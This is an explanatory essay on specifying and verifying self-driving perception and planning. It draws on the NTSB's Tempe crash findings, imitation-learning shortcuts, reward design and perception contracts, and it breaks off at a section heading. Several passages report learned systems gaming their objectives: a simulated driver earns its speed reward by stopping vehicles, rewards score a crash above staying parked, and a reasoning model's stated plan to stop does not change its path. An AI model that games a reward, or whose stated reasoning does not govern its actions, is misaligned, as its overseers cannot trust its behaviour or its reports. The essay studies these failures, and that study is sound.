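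Their clearest finding is what they call semantic drift. When developers retrain a network or change its design, its behaviour changes, but the documents still describe the earlier version. New abilities also bring requirements that nobody writes down. When a system that used to detect objects starts to predict where they will go, somebody should decide how far ahead it must predict, how accurately and how quickly. Otherwise, the testers have no pass mark. Each update also calls for fresh tests, and updates arrive faster than teams can test them. Even a better camera can add to the debt, because engineers have to recalibrate the software that combines its images with other sensor data.

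One machine learning engineer said the main requirement was that any regression "is justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". This again leaves open which errors matter more. Suppose a retrained detector finds 200 more cyclists at night but misses 20 wheelchair users whom the old version found. The total score improves, but without a written ranking of errors, whoever approves the release decides whether the exchange was worthwhile.

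Saeeda and Abraham attribute the debt to AI development moving faster than requirements management, and not only to carelessness. They suggest that companies keep a register of overdue checks. Their sample comes from European companies, and they don't claim it is statistically representative of the industry. Some of their categories also have little evidence behind them. For example, the one about new computing hardware relies on an interviewee who expects a move to quantum computers. Still, the drift they describe follows from how these systems are built, since retraining can change a detector's behaviour without anyone editing a requirement.

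### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

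Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its category. The goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever the category changed, the software stopped using the past positions and treated the object as new. Objects in the "other" category had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no set goal either. The software could still predict that they would cross, based on their measured speed, but only while it consistently classified them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

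| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
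| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system planned to steer round her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. It then waited one second, as Uber had designed it to do whenever avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s². Uber was worried about false alarms, and the delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. If the maximum permitted braking still could not prevent the crash, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began a plan to slow gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

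The classifier's mistakes were so damaging because engineers had made an object's history depend on its category, so the system lost the woman's track each time it reclassified her. A test that scores one frame at a time would not measure that loss. In such a test, "bicycle" is nearly right for a woman pushing a bicycle, and a switch from "vehicle" to "other" only replaces one wrong answer with another.

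The requirements also omitted the ordinary situation of a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Herzberg was crossing this way, and according to the NTSB, the system never classified her as a pedestrian because its design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Yet Uber's test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and the company trained operators to expect it.

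Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the recorded sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version. Uber reported that this version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres and would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This suggests that the sensors had collected enough information to detect her earlier. It is weaker evidence that the revised design was adequate in general, because Uber ran the test itself, used the crash that the changes were meant to address, and had made other changes too.

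The NTSB named a different probable cause, the operator's failure to watch the road while she streamed a video on her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and its decision to switch off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. Fortune (2019) reported that the Uber unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The gaps in the specification therefore probably would not have caused Herzberg's death by themselves, but a driverless car has no operator to make up for such gaps.

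### Learning to drive from recordings

A label for an object is usually right or wrong, but there is seldom only one acceptable way to drive through a junction. Imitation learning avoids having to define good driving by copying people. Developers record what the sensors detected and where the driver went, then train a network to minimise the difference:

(1/N) Σ ‖π(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the recorded input at moment i, yᵢ is the path the driver took, π(xᵢ) is the path the network produces, and N is the number of recorded moments. The specification amounts to "do what this driver did" and leaves out the driver's reasons.

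A network trained on recordings of human driving can easily mistake correlation for cause. A driver stays at a junction because the light is red, but in the recordings a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, whatever the reason. A network that receives the car's speed can therefore match most of the data by continuing as before, while learning little about traffic lights. It may then fail to set off when the light turns green.

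Open-loop testing, which scores a network's outputs on recorded data, can hide this fault because every input includes the human driver's speed. The recorded car sets off at the green light regardless of the network's output. From then on, the inputs show a moving car, and the network predicts that it will keep moving. In closed-loop testing, the network's outputs control the vehicle, so the car stays stopped if the network fails to start it moving.

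*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can closely match recorded human driving without seeing the road. A small network called Ego-MLP received only the car's speed, acceleration and rotation, and a driving command such as "turn left". On nuScenes, a popular set of recorded drives, Ego-MLP's planned paths were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's over three seconds. VAD and UniAD, two well-known camera-based planners that also received the car's motion, averaged 0.37 and 0.46 metres. All three had similar collision rates. The car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the dataset, where continuing at the current speed is often enough to match the driver.

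They then altered VAD's inputs. With blank camera images, its ability to detect objects collapsed, but its average planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the images unchanged and halved the speed value it received, the error rose to 3.19 metres.

Li and colleagues also counted how often the planned paths ran into the edge of the road, which the usual scores ignored. UniAD, which uses cameras, did so in 1.59% of cases, compared with 2.93% for Ego-MLP, which does not. An optional step in UniAD that moves its path away from other road users reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of hitting the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%. The new measure can also favor a planner that barely moves. When VAD received a speed of zero, it planned to stay almost still and scored better on road edges than any planner in the comparison.

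Newer models combine images with language and write out their reasoning before planning a path, which ought to make such shortcuts less likely. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More Than Meets the Eye?* with about 50,000 examples from real drives, to which they added written explanations. They trained some models on the full examples and others with parts removed. A model given only text about the car's motion, history and route, without images or written reasoning, planned at least as well as the full model. Further training with rewards for accurate plans and properly formatted reasoning did not substantially change this.

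*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) showed that NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, a reasoning model of the same general kind, can fail to avoid a hazard even when it has learned to see it. In simulations with a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into the obstacle, although a simple decoder could detect it almost perfectly from the model's internal data. On ordinary driving clips, removing the record of the car's own motion changed the model's planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

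The written reasoning had even less influence. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by less than half a metre. In closed-loop tests, the model hit a stopped car in 13 of 24 scenes where it had to brake. It hit none after the researchers penalised paths close to the obstacle during path generation, so the model was able to produce a safe stop. The penalty used the obstacle's exact position, which a car on the road would have to estimate.

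### What a reward is willing to trade

Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn the highest total reward, so developers can reward good outcomes instead of having the system copy a driver. This requires them to assign a numerical value to every outcome they care about, though they don't have to know how to drive well.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposed eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications. A reward function that fails any of the first four is faulty: it rewards behaviour instead of outcomes, ranks two drives differently from how people would, sets the wrong tolerance for risk, or contains a loophole. The other four look for warning signs: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

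The check on risk asks how often a car could crash before it would score better by staying parked. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 100 points for a crash, while a parked car scores zero. A car that crashes once every 101 kilometres is then 1 point ahead of the parked car after each crash. To demand a million kilometres between crashes, the penalty would have to be a million points. Knox and colleagues express this more generally with three drives, one that succeeds, one that crashes halfway and one that never starts:

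G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

G is the total reward for a drive, and p is the probability of success at which driving and staying parked are equally good. A low p means that driving can score better than staying parked even if crashes are frequent.

They could calculate these totals for nine of the rewards. Seven gave a higher score to the drive that crashed halfway than to the car that stayed parked. Even the strictest of the nine allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as they estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. That estimate is rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One of the nine systems was for a racing game, and all the rewards came from published research, so they may differ from those companies use privately.

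Low crash penalties have a practical use in training, because an untrained policy that loses a million points for each crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value. They object to treating the low value as the definition of good driving.

At least 13 of the 19 publications also rewarded habits that usually accompany good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight teams that described their methods adjusted the reward by trial and error until the results looked satisfactory. Trial and error can remove obvious faults, but it ties the reward to the roads and training method the team happened to try. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement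 Learning* (2024) later found many of the same difficulties, and added that a reward must suit the region, weather and type of road.

### Rewards in recent driving models

Developers now often train a driving model on human recordings first and then improve it with rewards. Many use the score from NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded scenes, as the reward:

score = collision × road area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

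Each term lies between 0 and 1. The first two multiply the rest, so an at-fault collision can reduce the score to zero, however much progress the car makes. This avoids the worst fault that Knox and colleagues found, because a guaranteed crash no longer scores better than standing still.

The average score can favour a risky car over a cautious one. A car that stands still earns at most 7/12, or about 0.58, if it gets no credit for progress. A car that scores a perfect 1 in 60% of scenes and crashes in the other 40%, scoring 0, averages 0.60. More realistically, if driving faster raised the score from 0.95 to 1, the gain would offset a crash in one out of every 20 four-second scenes. No regulator would accept that trade-off, though the benchmark favours difficult scenes, so the rate does not translate directly into crashes per hour.

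*Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) shows how strongly the reward weights influence training. The experiment began with a planner that had learned from human examples but made little progress when driving. When its reward emphasised progress, it quickly learned to drive aggressively, and its overall score fell well below its starting level. When the reward emphasised safety, the planner stayed cautious and improved slowly. The paper proposes training for progress first and safety afterwards, so the final behaviour depends on the order of the rewards as well as their weights.

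*CARE-Drive* (2026) adds a further reward for progress and compares different weights for it. A weight of 1 raised the test score from 88.738 to 88.840 out of 100, while a weight of 2 lowered it slightly. This is a more orderly version of the tuning that Knox and colleagues described. But the score used to compare the weights is also the basis of the reward, so the comparison can't show whether the score measures the right things.

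Loopholes also persist. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) trains simulated drivers whose behaviour researchers can adjust. An early version scored high on its speed reward mainly by stopping vehicles. The researchers caught this because they also measured how many vehicles had stalled, which the reward did not take into account.

Some developers have tried to avoid writing the reward by hand. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) calls that work laborious and prone to error, and takes part of its reward from models that compare the driving scene with text descriptions. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a vision-language model to judge planned paths. Such a model might recognise a badly timed overtaking manoeuvre that no formula covers. However, its judgement also comes from training data, so another learned function now determines what counts as good driving.

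In other cases, the reward still mostly encourages imitation. *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards a model largely for formatting its output correctly and matching recorded actions and paths. *DriveDPO* (2025) criticises TrajHF, a concurrent system, for matching human driving styles without explicitly considering safety, and trains its own model to favour safer paths. Matching human driving styles and driving safely are evidently different enough to need separate training.

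### The case for human data

The best argument for learning from people is that driving depends on norms that no rulebook contains. Drivers edge forward at a busy junction to show that they intend to go, and leave a gap so that someone can turn out of a side street. They slow down beside a ball that has rolled into the road because a child may follow it. Most of them could not list these habits, but a large enough collection of drives contains thousands of examples. Song and colleagues chose real recordings partly because simulated drives miss the nuances of human driving. Written rules also have a poor record here. A few hours of video from Tempe could have shown Uber's engineers that their rule about where pedestrians cross was wrong.

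This is a good reason to use human data, but the data contain bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs and passing stopped school buses. Averaging human drivers also doesn't produce the careful and competent driver described in British law.

Rare dangers are another problem. Cercola and colleagues point out that human drivers seldom find themselves heading towards a stationary obstacle in their own lane and having to brake, because they react earlier. Recordings of good driving therefore contain few examples of how to recover from mistakes. On ordinary recorded scenes, which mostly required no braking, only 2.5% of Alpamayo's planned paths overlapped an obstacle, so a developer who tested it only on such scenes would have had little reason to worry.

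Developers can choose which recorded drives to train on, and this probably helps more than adding drives indiscriminately. They could remove every recording in which a driver rolls through a stop sign, but to find those recordings they would need a written definition of a stop.

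## Partial specifications for perception

Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, but developers can still write machine-checkable requirements for a pedestrian detector. They can compare the detector with people, who recognise pedestrians without a definition. They can state what the whole vehicle must do and leave the detector unspecified. They can work out which of the detector's errors could cause a crash and limit those, or prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as the errors stay within a bound. Each approach leaves some behaviour open and depends on assumptions about the road that may be wrong.

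### People as the reference

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) start from the rule that if a change to an image does not affect what people recognise in it, it should not affect what a machine recognises either. For example, if people can still tell that a picture contains a car after frost has covered part of the lens, a detector should still detect the car too.

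To test this, they need to measure how much an image has changed. The settings of an image-editing program are a poor guide, because the same increase in brightness can reveal a car in a dark picture and hide one in a bright picture. They use two existing measures of image quality instead. VSNR estimates whether a person would notice the change at all, and VIF estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. They define the visual change Δ as follows:

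Δ = 0, if VSNR is infinite or VIF is greater than 1

Δ = 1 − VIF, otherwise

An infinite VSNR means that people cannot see the change, and a VIF above 1 means that the change improved the picture. The picture is not visibly worse in either case, so the visual change is zero. A visual change close to 1 means that little of the original picture is left.

They then set two requirements. Under correctness-preservation, for visual changes up to a threshold, the machine must be at least as accurate on the changed images as on the originals. Under prediction-preservation, for visual changes up to a separate threshold, the machine must keep its original answer at least as often as it does after barely visible changes. Developers can check prediction-preservation without labeled images.

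The thresholds come from experiments with about 2,000 people. Each participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and had to choose whether it showed a car. The researchers altered the pictures in eight ways: frost, defocus blur, random noise, JPEG compression, brightness changes, contrast changes and two kinds of colour change. They set each threshold where people's performance began to fall significantly. The frost thresholds were 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for prediction, so a car detector should lose no accuracy in frost up to a visual change of 0.84.

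None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the shortfall varied widely. Some classifiers for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, lost 7 or 8 percentage points of accuracy when the contrast changed. Classifiers for the larger photographs of ImageNet typically lost half a point or less, and several came close to meeting the prediction requirement.

For the better classifiers, the failure is weaker evidence than it sounds. ResNet50, a widely used network, correctly classified 99.53% of the original photographs and 99.08% of the noisy ones. Because of statistical uncertainty in the comparison, a classifier had to score about 1 percentage point higher on the noisy photographs than on the originals to pass. ResNet50 could not do this because its score on the originals was already within half a point of 100%.

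Checking both requirements exposed faults that measuring accuracy alone would miss. Under JPEG compression, one classifier ranked second of seven for preserving accuracy but last for preserving its predictions. On a moving vehicle, a detector like this could keep changing its classification of the same object, which was part of what went wrong in Tempe.

Both requirements are relative to the machine's performance on the original images. In an example from Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 classifies one image in three correctly both before and after a change in brightness, which satisfies correctness-preservation. A detector that misses most wheelchair users on a clear day could also pass if it missed them equally often in frost. Developers therefore need a separate requirement for performance on clear images.

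The thresholds also apply only to one task and one kind of image. For frost on CIFAR-10, the correctness threshold is 0.61 instead of 0.84. A company would have to repeat the experiment for pedestrians, and probably again after changing its cameras.

A detector that shares human limits may not be safe enough either. Hu and colleagues treat human performance as a minimum, and their rule requires nothing beyond the threshold. If fog hides a cyclist from people, a detector that misses her still complies. A human driver who can't see well can slow down, but a requirement for the detector alone does not limit the car's speed. The 200-millisecond glimpse might also make the thresholds too lenient, since drivers usually have longer to look.

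### A rule for the whole vehicle

The minimum-distance rule that Seshia and colleagues prefer to a definition of a pedestrian is a system-level specification, and it is easy to write in the notation of the stop-sign rule:

G ( moving → distance ≥ d )

A verifier returns either "yes" or an example of a drive that breaks the rule. Seshia and colleagues also suggest using logics that return a number instead of a yes or no. If the required minimum distance d is 1 metre and the vehicle never comes closer than 1.2 metres to anything, the margin is 0.2 metres. Engineers can then see that an update that cuts the margin to 0.05 metres has made the vehicle worse, even though both versions pass.

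The rule applies to a woman in a wheelchair, a child in a Halloween costume and a fallen branch, so nobody has to list them. But it also applies to a drifting plastic bag. If the developers exclude bags so that the vehicle doesn't brake for them, they have to define a bag, and the original difficulty returns. A single distance for everything is also crude, since most people would want a car to leave more room for a child than for a bollard.

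The verifier also needs a model of the surroundings, which is harder to get right than the rule. If the model allows other road users to do anything that is physically possible, the verifier will report many crashes that would never happen. If it is more restrictive, the proof covers only the behaviour that it allows. Seshia and colleagues propose finding the assumptions under which the rule holds and having the vehicle monitor them as it drives. One assumption might be that no nearby car is accelerating above a certain rate. Ideally the assumptions would be as weak as possible, but the vehicle must be able to check them quickly, so engineers may have to accept stronger ones. By 2017, Seshia and colleagues had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

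A rule for the whole vehicle is least helpful to the people who build the detector, because it doesn't specify how many frames the detector may miss or how large its distance errors may be. Seshia and colleagues accept that a component needs its own specification to be tested, but think a "likely specification", inferred from behaviour and other evidence, could be enough. However, a specification inferred from a flawed detector may include its flaws as intended behaviour.

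### Working back from crashes

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) examines how safety claims about a vehicle relate to performance claims about its detector. It discusses an earlier template for safety cases, which gave a crash rate as an example of a claim about a vehicle and an 87% detection rate for traffic lights as an example of a claim about a detector. The template did not show how the detection rate affected the crash rate.

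Their method starts with a dangerous situation, such as approaching a stopped car. Engineers work out which sequences of perception errors would make the vehicle hit the car, and then multiply three quantities:

crash rate = exposure × misperception rate × probability of a crash

Exposure is how often the situation arises. The misperception rate is the chance that perception makes a dangerous sequence of errors in that situation, and the last term is the chance that such a sequence ends in a crash. Engineers can split the misperception rate further by conditions that affect perception, such as rain.

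Suppose a vehicle approaches a stopped car 200,000 times in a million kilometres, 180,000 times in dry weather and 20,000 times in rain. The chance of a dangerous sequence is one in a million in dry weather and one in 10,000 in rain. The expected number of dangerous sequences is then 0.18 in dry weather and 2 in rain. If half of them end in a crash, there are on average 1.09 crashes per million kilometres, 1 of them in rain. Making the detector ten times better in rain would reduce the total to 0.19, while the same improvement in dry weather would only reduce it to about 1.01.

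Engineers repeat this for every situation they have identified, add up the results, and include an allowance for situations they have missed. Salay and colleagues suggest that the allowance could be based on the 0.6% of reported light-vehicle crashes that a published list of pre-crash situations does not cover. This assumes that automated vehicles crash in the same situations as people do, but Uber's car in Tempe lost its record of a woman's path each time it reclassified her, which is not how human drivers usually fail.

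Unlike an ordinary test score, the calculation separates harmful errors from harmless ones. Missing a car on a distant side street adds nothing to the bound, and neither does missing the car ahead in a single frame.

Salay and colleagues tried the method on PointPillars, a detector that uses lidar, in a vehicle limited to 40 km/h. They used physics and simulation to find that losing 0.48 seconds of braking at the worst moment, or about five frames at ten frames a second, could make a collision with a stopped car unavoidable. The vehicle's tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, keeps tracking a car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. The detector therefore has to miss the car at least 14 times before the vehicle is in danger.

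They measured the detector's misses on KITTI, a set of recordings made in Karlsruhe in clear summer weather:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on this share, at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Upper limit on the chance of 14 or more misses in one approach | 0.00115% | 0.206% |

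Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of the combined risk in this calculation, although they make up less than 5% of all scenes and the detector did slightly better in them. Their share is so large because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. Collecting more crowded scenes might therefore lower the bound with less effort than improving the detector.

The final upper bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, or about one crash every 5,000 kilometres at 40 km/h. No company could put a car that crashed that often on the road, but the bound is deliberately pessimistic. Salay and colleagues assumed that the car meets a stopped vehicle at every junction and that every sequence with 14 or more misses causes a crash.

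Salay and colleagues also assume that each miss is independent of the others, which makes the bound too optimistic. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary cars, but a detector that misses an oddly shaped trailer in one frame will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, the 5% of missed frames could all come from a few unusual vehicles that the detector always misses. The car would then fail to detect one stopped vehicle in 20 throughout its approach, and no tracker could make up for that. Salay and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest separate calculations for typical and unusual cars, which requires someone to decide which cars are unusual.

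The method does suit software that changes often, because developers who retrain a detector can keep the structure of the argument and recalculate only the figures that depend on the detector's errors. It would also have exposed the trade-off in the earlier example, where a retrained detector found more cyclists but missed more wheelchair users, provided somebody had listed wheelchair users as a separate condition.

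### Proving safety within an error bound

Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* uses an unreliable speedometer to explain perception contracts. If the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 mph, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 mph below the limit. Similarly, engineers can establish the maximum error in a vehicle's perception and prove that the controller is safe for any error up to that size.

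A perception contract M assigns to each true state x of the vehicle a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x), for every x in R and every e in E

correctness: f(x, g(y)) is in R, for every x in R and every y in M(x)

Here h is the perception system, e stands for conditions such as weather and light, and E is the range of conditions that the contract covers. The controller g turns an estimate y into a command, and f gives the vehicle's next state. R is a set of safe states that the vehicle must never leave. If the vehicle starts in R and both conditions hold, its next state is in R and, by induction, so is every later state, as in the proof for RSS.

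The acceptable error usually depends on where the vehicle is. Suppose a car in the middle of its lane has 80 cm of free space on either side, and at each step its controller moves it 5 cm towards the estimated centre. If the car is 10 cm right of centre and perception places it on the left, the controller moves it to 15 cm right of centre, which is harmless. If the same error happens 78 cm right of centre, the car crosses the line. So the contract can allow left-right errors near the centre but not near the edge.

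*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) studies a lane-keeping system. The LaneNet network finds the lane markings in a camera image, and the software uses them to estimate the car's heading and its distance from the centre of the lane. The requirement is only that the car stays in its lane, so nobody has to define a lane marking in pixels.

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method for finding such contracts. The method starts with a controller that is safe when perception is perfect, and a set of images with known true positions. A learning algorithm proposes a formula that covers all the errors the network made on those images. A verifier checks whether the vehicle would stay safe with every error the formula allows. If not, the verifier returns a counterexample and the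 algorithm tries again. The paper applies the method to an electric vehicle following a lane and a farm robot driving between rows of crops. The contracts also held up well on images from later drives.

The verifier can prove correctness, but Astorga and colleagues point out that nobody can prove conformance, because there is no formal description of which images correspond to which true position. Developers can only test conformance. These tests are still more informative than watching whether the vehicle leaves its lane. A car may stay on a dry road despite an error that would have taken it off a wet one, and checking against the contract can catch that error.

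A contract can also help to set the ODD. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies an automated aircraft landing system that finds the runway with a camera. The paper's algorithm builds a contract for a wide range of conditions, such as the amount of light or snow, and tries to prove that the aircraft will settle onto its planned path. If the proof fails, the algorithm narrows the range and tries again, so it finds the contract and the permitted conditions together.

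Their method measures the rate of conformance from samples. It needs n = −ln δ / (2ε²) samples, where ε is the allowed gap between the measured and true rates and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With a gap of 1 percentage point and a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, n is about 34,500. But the proof of stability requires every estimate to conform, so a system that is almost certainly within the contract 95% of the time doesn't meet the proof's condition. The 95% also applies only if conditions occur as often as they did in the samples.

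*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses contracts to correct perception while the vehicle is driving. The vehicle doesn't know its true state, so the method reverses the contract to find which true states could have produced the current estimate. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of them. If perception places the car ahead at 20 metres but it could be anywhere from 14 to 22 metres away, the controller behaves as if that car were 14 metres away. A neural network that produces a range of possible answers learns the reverse contract from data.

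They tested the idea in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a car that had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. The car used LaneNet to find the lane and YOLOv8n, a small object detector, to find the vehicle ahead. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real networks, it was safe in only nine, all in clear weather, and in the other 45 it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73%) safe. These drives took 2.8% longer on average, so the correction evidently did not work by making the car drive much more slowly.

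The correction's success depended heavily on the controller. The networks and the correction were the same throughout, but the correction made 15 of 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and six of 15 with the third. A developer therefore can't certify a detector in isolation as accurate enough, because which errors matter depends on how the rest of the car uses the detector's output.

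Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state fell outside the learned contract's range. On test data, the true state was inside the range 91.2% of the time, so in a system that produces ten estimates a second, it would fall outside almost once a second. Most of these misses would do no harm, but the proof doesn't cover any of them. The results also come from a simulator whose weather varies in a few known ways, so they are better evidence that the correction works than that it would reach 73% on a real road.

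Other recent work has the same gap. In a test with a small-scale racing car, *VISION-SLS* (2026) kept the car safe in every run, compared with 93% of runs for an earlier method, but it guarantees safety only if its bound on perception error is valid. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) tries to close the gap by verifying a probabilistic model of the system and then validating that model where the system will operate. The resulting guarantee is only probabilistic, but a stronger one probably can't be justified for a camera on a public street.

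### A second network or a simulator as the reference

Some researchers let another piece of software define the objects. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, train a second network, g, to recognise stop signs and use it in a rule for the driving network f:

if g(image) = "yes", then f(image) = "decelerate"

A verifier can check this for every possible image, including images that nobody has collected. However, g also learned from examples, so the rule's usefulness depends on g's accuracy. If neither network recognises a stop sign half hidden by leaves, the rule holds and the car drives on. Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data, and preferably with a different design, to make shared mistakes less likely. They also suggest that regulators could supply such networks. This would give every manufacturer the same standard, but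 anything the regulator's network failed to recognise would then go unnoticed in every car.

Xie and colleagues ran small experiments. All the traffic-sign networks satisfied a simpler rule, that f must predict the same sign as g, but the researchers think this was because the images were only 16 by 16 pixels. With handwritten digits, the verifier found violations in every case it finished.

A simulator can be the reference because it knows what it has drawn. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, propose checking that perception can recover the settings from which a simulator made an image:

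‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε, for every s

Here s is the list of settings, such as the number and positions of pedestrians, g is now the simulator, p is the perception system and ε is the tolerated error. A proof would cover every scene the simulator could produce. But a pedestrian is then whatever the simulator draws as one, so if it never draws people in wheelchairs, the proof doesn't cover them. The simulator must also be realistic, and its inner workings must be simple enough to write as logic. Girard-Satabin and colleagues illustrated the idea with tiny black-and-white pictures in which each obstacle was a single pixel. More recently, *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) calculates bounds on how an image can change as the vehicle's position changes, and tests this method on benchmark control problems.

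The circularity is greatest when the reference comes from the network under test. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) identifies patterns in which of a network's internal units switch on for each category, then proves that any image with the pattern for "1", say, will receive the label "1". On a standard set of handwritten digits, such patterns covered up to 84% of unseen test images, whereas proofs about images very close to the training images covered none. The patterns substantially extend what a verifier can cover, but they describe only what the network has learned. If it has learned to treat wheelchair users as background, it may have a consistent pattern for doing so.

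### What each approach assumes about the road

A company that developed its vehicles in a dry, warm city may want to operate them in one with snowy winters. How much of its earlier work remains valid depends on what it assumed about the environment.

| Approach | Assumption about the environment | Effect of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | The dangers are the listed changes to images, in scenes like those that people judged | The company repeats the experiment with snowy scenes |
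| Distance rule | The road and other road users behave as the model allows | The rule stays, but the proof needs new limits on braking and grip |
| Crash bound | The company knows how often each dangerous situation and condition occurs | It needs new frequencies and new test data, and fewer missed frames may be tolerable |
| Perception contract | Perception stays within the bound in every condition covered | It needs new data and a new proof, or an ODD that excludes heavy snow |

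A human reference requires the narrowest assumption about the environment, because it concerns pictures and not traffic. It works well for frost on the lens. However, snow that buries the kerb and pushes pedestrians into the road changes the scene itself, and comparing a clean picture with a frosted one will not reveal that danger. A perception contract supports the strongest conclusion, but one unlisted condition, such as glare from wet snow, can invalidate it. The crash bound tolerates imperfect perception better because it allows for some errors, but its total would be wrong if the estimate of how often it snows were wrong.

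The crash bound is probably the best place to start for a company that has to choose, because it shows which errors are worth a contract or an experiment with people. It can't be used to detect when its assumptions fail on the road. The monitoring that Seshia and colleagues propose could do that for assumptions about things the vehicle can measure, such as the speed of nearby traffic. Monitoring can't directly check whether perception is within its error bound, because that requires the true positions of the objects, which the detector is there to estimate.

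## Robustness to weather, sensor faults and deliberate interference

A car on the road can't measure its own perception errors, so its developers have to find out beforehand how much those errors grow when rain, mud or a vandal changes what the sensors record. A detector can work well in rain but badly in low sun, so developers who claim robustness have to specify the changes, their severity and the performance that the system must maintain under them.

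### Average and worst-case robustness

Let T be the stated set of conditions, s(t) the detector's score in condition t, and p(t) the share of driving that takes place in that condition. Developers can then summarise robustness in two ways:

average robustness = Σ p(t) × s(t), summed over every t in T

worst-case robustness = the lowest s(t) for any t in T

Suppose two detectors find the following shares of pedestrians:

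| | Share of driving | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 90% | 99% | 97% |
| Rain | 9% | 95% | 95% |
| Low sun | 1% | 60% | 90% |
| Average | | 98.25% | 96.75% |
| Worst case | | 60% | 90% |

Over a year, detector A would miss about half as many pedestrians as detector B, but it misses four in ten when the sun is low. A company might reasonably choose A if its cars can recognise low sun and slow down. Otherwise, B is probably the safer choice.

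The average and the worst case both depend on choices. The average changes when the company moves its cars from a dry city to a wet one. The worst case can be calculated without knowing how often each condition occurs, but it can fall when someone divides a condition more finely. If A finds 70% of pedestrians in low sun on dry roads and 30% on wet ones, its worst case is 30% instead of 60%, although the detector is the same.

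### Corrupted inputs, distribution shift and interference

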